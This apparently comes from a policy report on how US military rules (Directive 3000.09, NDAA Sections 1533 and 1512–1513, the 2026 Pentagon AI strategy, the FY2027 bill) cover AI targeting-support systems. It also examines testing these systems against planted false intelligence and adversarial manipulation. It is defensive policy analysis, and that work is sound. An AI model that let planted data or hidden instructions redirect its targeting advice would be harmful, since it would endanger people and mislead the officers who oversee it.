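The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The original 2012 version, quoted by FAS, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A 2023 version replaced it but kept the same focus. An AI-DSS proposes a target and leaves the firing to people and other systems, so it falls outside the directive, even if the officer approves every target it proposes.

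This gap directly affects the protection against deception. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in which Senator Ruben Gallego listed what the directive's procedures should ensure, including that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". That standard applies to a missile that chooses its own target but not to software whose recommendation leads an officer to aim a howitzer.

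On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Gallego (2026) worried that the update might shorten testing or weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it or extended the directive to decision support.

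Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the directive to cover such systems. They make four recommendations:

1. **Accountability.** The Pentagon should name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators should carefully review each target at each stage, the software should keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers should review the system as a means or method of warfare.
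2. **Research and testing.** The Pentagon should pay for more testing now, before its general testing framework is ready. It should also develop tools that find and fix weaknesses to manipulation, and test systems in realistic simulated "military ranges".
3. **Purchasing standards.** Vendors should have to show that a system resists manipulation, follows its operators' intent and gives a faithful account of its reasoning.
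4. **Training.** Operators, commanders and technical staff should learn how these systems fail.

The second recommendation would probably do the most against planted data, because the third depends on it: a buyer can't require resistance to manipulation without a way to measure it. Records of a model's reasoning would help investigators, but they may not expose an informant's false report, because a model that relied on the report would accurately cite the informant as its source. In a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day, careful review of each one would require many more reviewers or fewer targets.

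### Section 1533 and its first deadline

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI, including software that only gives advice. The relevant law is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. It requires a team from across the department, led by the chief AI officer, to write standards for the performance, testing, documentation and security of AI models. The deadlines are:

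- **1 June 2026:** set up the team.
- **1 January 2027:** choose the organisations that will lead on each area of use.
- **1 June 2027:** finish the assessment framework.
- **1 January 2028:** finish assessing all major AI systems.

A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other departmental work, and a compromise of the connected information system would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 users would not, however dangerous its mistakes. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticise the user threshold and note that Congress set no minimum level of performance.

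According to Kane and Chaudhry, the team had not been set up by mid-August, nor had the testing sandbox and steering committee that the same act required. Even if they are on schedule, the first full assessments could come more than two years after the law passed, and the Pentagon may have replaced its models several times by then.

Other parts of the act come closer to the problem of hostile data. Basumallik and colleagues explain that Section 1513 calls for security standards for AI contractors, covering data poisoning and tampering. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for the department's own AI and a report on threats by 31 August 2026. Lawfare notes that another section requires the intelligence agencies, which supply much of the information a military system uses, to set testing standards according to risk. All these provisions leave officials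 to decide whether a test must include believable false reports.

### The January strategy and the renamed office

While Congress asked for more assessment, the Pentagon's leaders tried to remove obstacles to using AI. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It also requires the AI office to make new models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release.

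The board cannot waive section 1533 because it is a statute. But the framework the statute requires is not due until June 2027, so until then most detailed testing rules will come from the Pentagon, and the board can waive those. The strategy gives officials who want to field a system quickly a way around a test, though it does not order anyone to skip tests for planted data. It does not create an equally powerful board for officials who want to delay a system.

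The Pentagon has also lost people who could do the testing. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, Kane and Chaudhry report. The responsible AI unit, which had begun to develop clearer testing procedures, also lost staff.

Since the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, it has also published less about itself. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's new website named only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the director appointed in August had left that post and that several other senior positions were empty. The new name does not change the law, so the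 head of the office still has to lead the team under section 1533. But outsiders no longer know whom to ask whether Maven has passed a test for planted data.

### The defence bill for 2027

The next authorisation act could go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would provide much of the provenance described above. Testers would have to confirm that the systems work against "adaptive adversaries", and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would assign the testing to the office whose staff Hegseth halved, and the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut in that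 office's budget.

The House committee's version is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify the commanders responsible. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reporting would be particularly useful against deception, because a headquarters that discovered a planted report could warn others that use the same source.

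A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a trial of automated tools for managing the security of AI systems' data, as well as changes to an alternative testing route for some programmes. Such tools usually identify where sensitive data is and who can access it. They would help against the weaknesses described in the NGC2 memo, but not against a false report that arrives through a permitted channel.

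Some allies have rules with a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. JSP 936, a British directive from November 2024, applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including software that only advises, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for the use of AI. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI, including reliability and traceability. Traceability means people can review how a system reached its result. Neither JSP 936 nor the NATO principles limit how often planted data may change a system's advice.

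### Delay also costs lives

There is a serious case for fielding new tools quickly. If a tool gets artillery fire to a unit under attack in seconds instead of minutes, soldiers may die for lack of it during each month of testing. Anduril, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, said that crews using its software in a Colorado exercise fired within seconds, while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. That is a vendor's account, but slow approval is a real problem. Certifying a system for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, longer than many AI models stay current.

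Hegseth's strategy argues in general terms that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* made the same point about NGC2. Security is also a reason to replace models quickly, since newer ones have generally resisted hidden instructions better. A headquarters that waits a year for a certificate may be using a more easily manipulated model in the meantime.

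Whether a test is worth the delay depends on numbers that nobody has published. If a tool would save one life a week, delaying it six weeks for a test would result in six deaths that it could have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that the test reveals a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 people, the test saves ten lives on average, so it is worth the delay. If the chance is 5%, the test saves only five, and the Pentagon should field the tool at once. The strategy is based on the assumption that the second case is typical, but nobody can check this without test results.

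The military can also usually field a tool for some uses before others. The Army could use a new model for supply planning while testers attack a copy of it with planted intelligence, and allow its use in targeting when they have finished. Testing may even speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators avoid systems they do not trust. They also cite the Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew. Patriot had been tested for decades, but its crews had learned to trust it and had no way to question its sensor readings.
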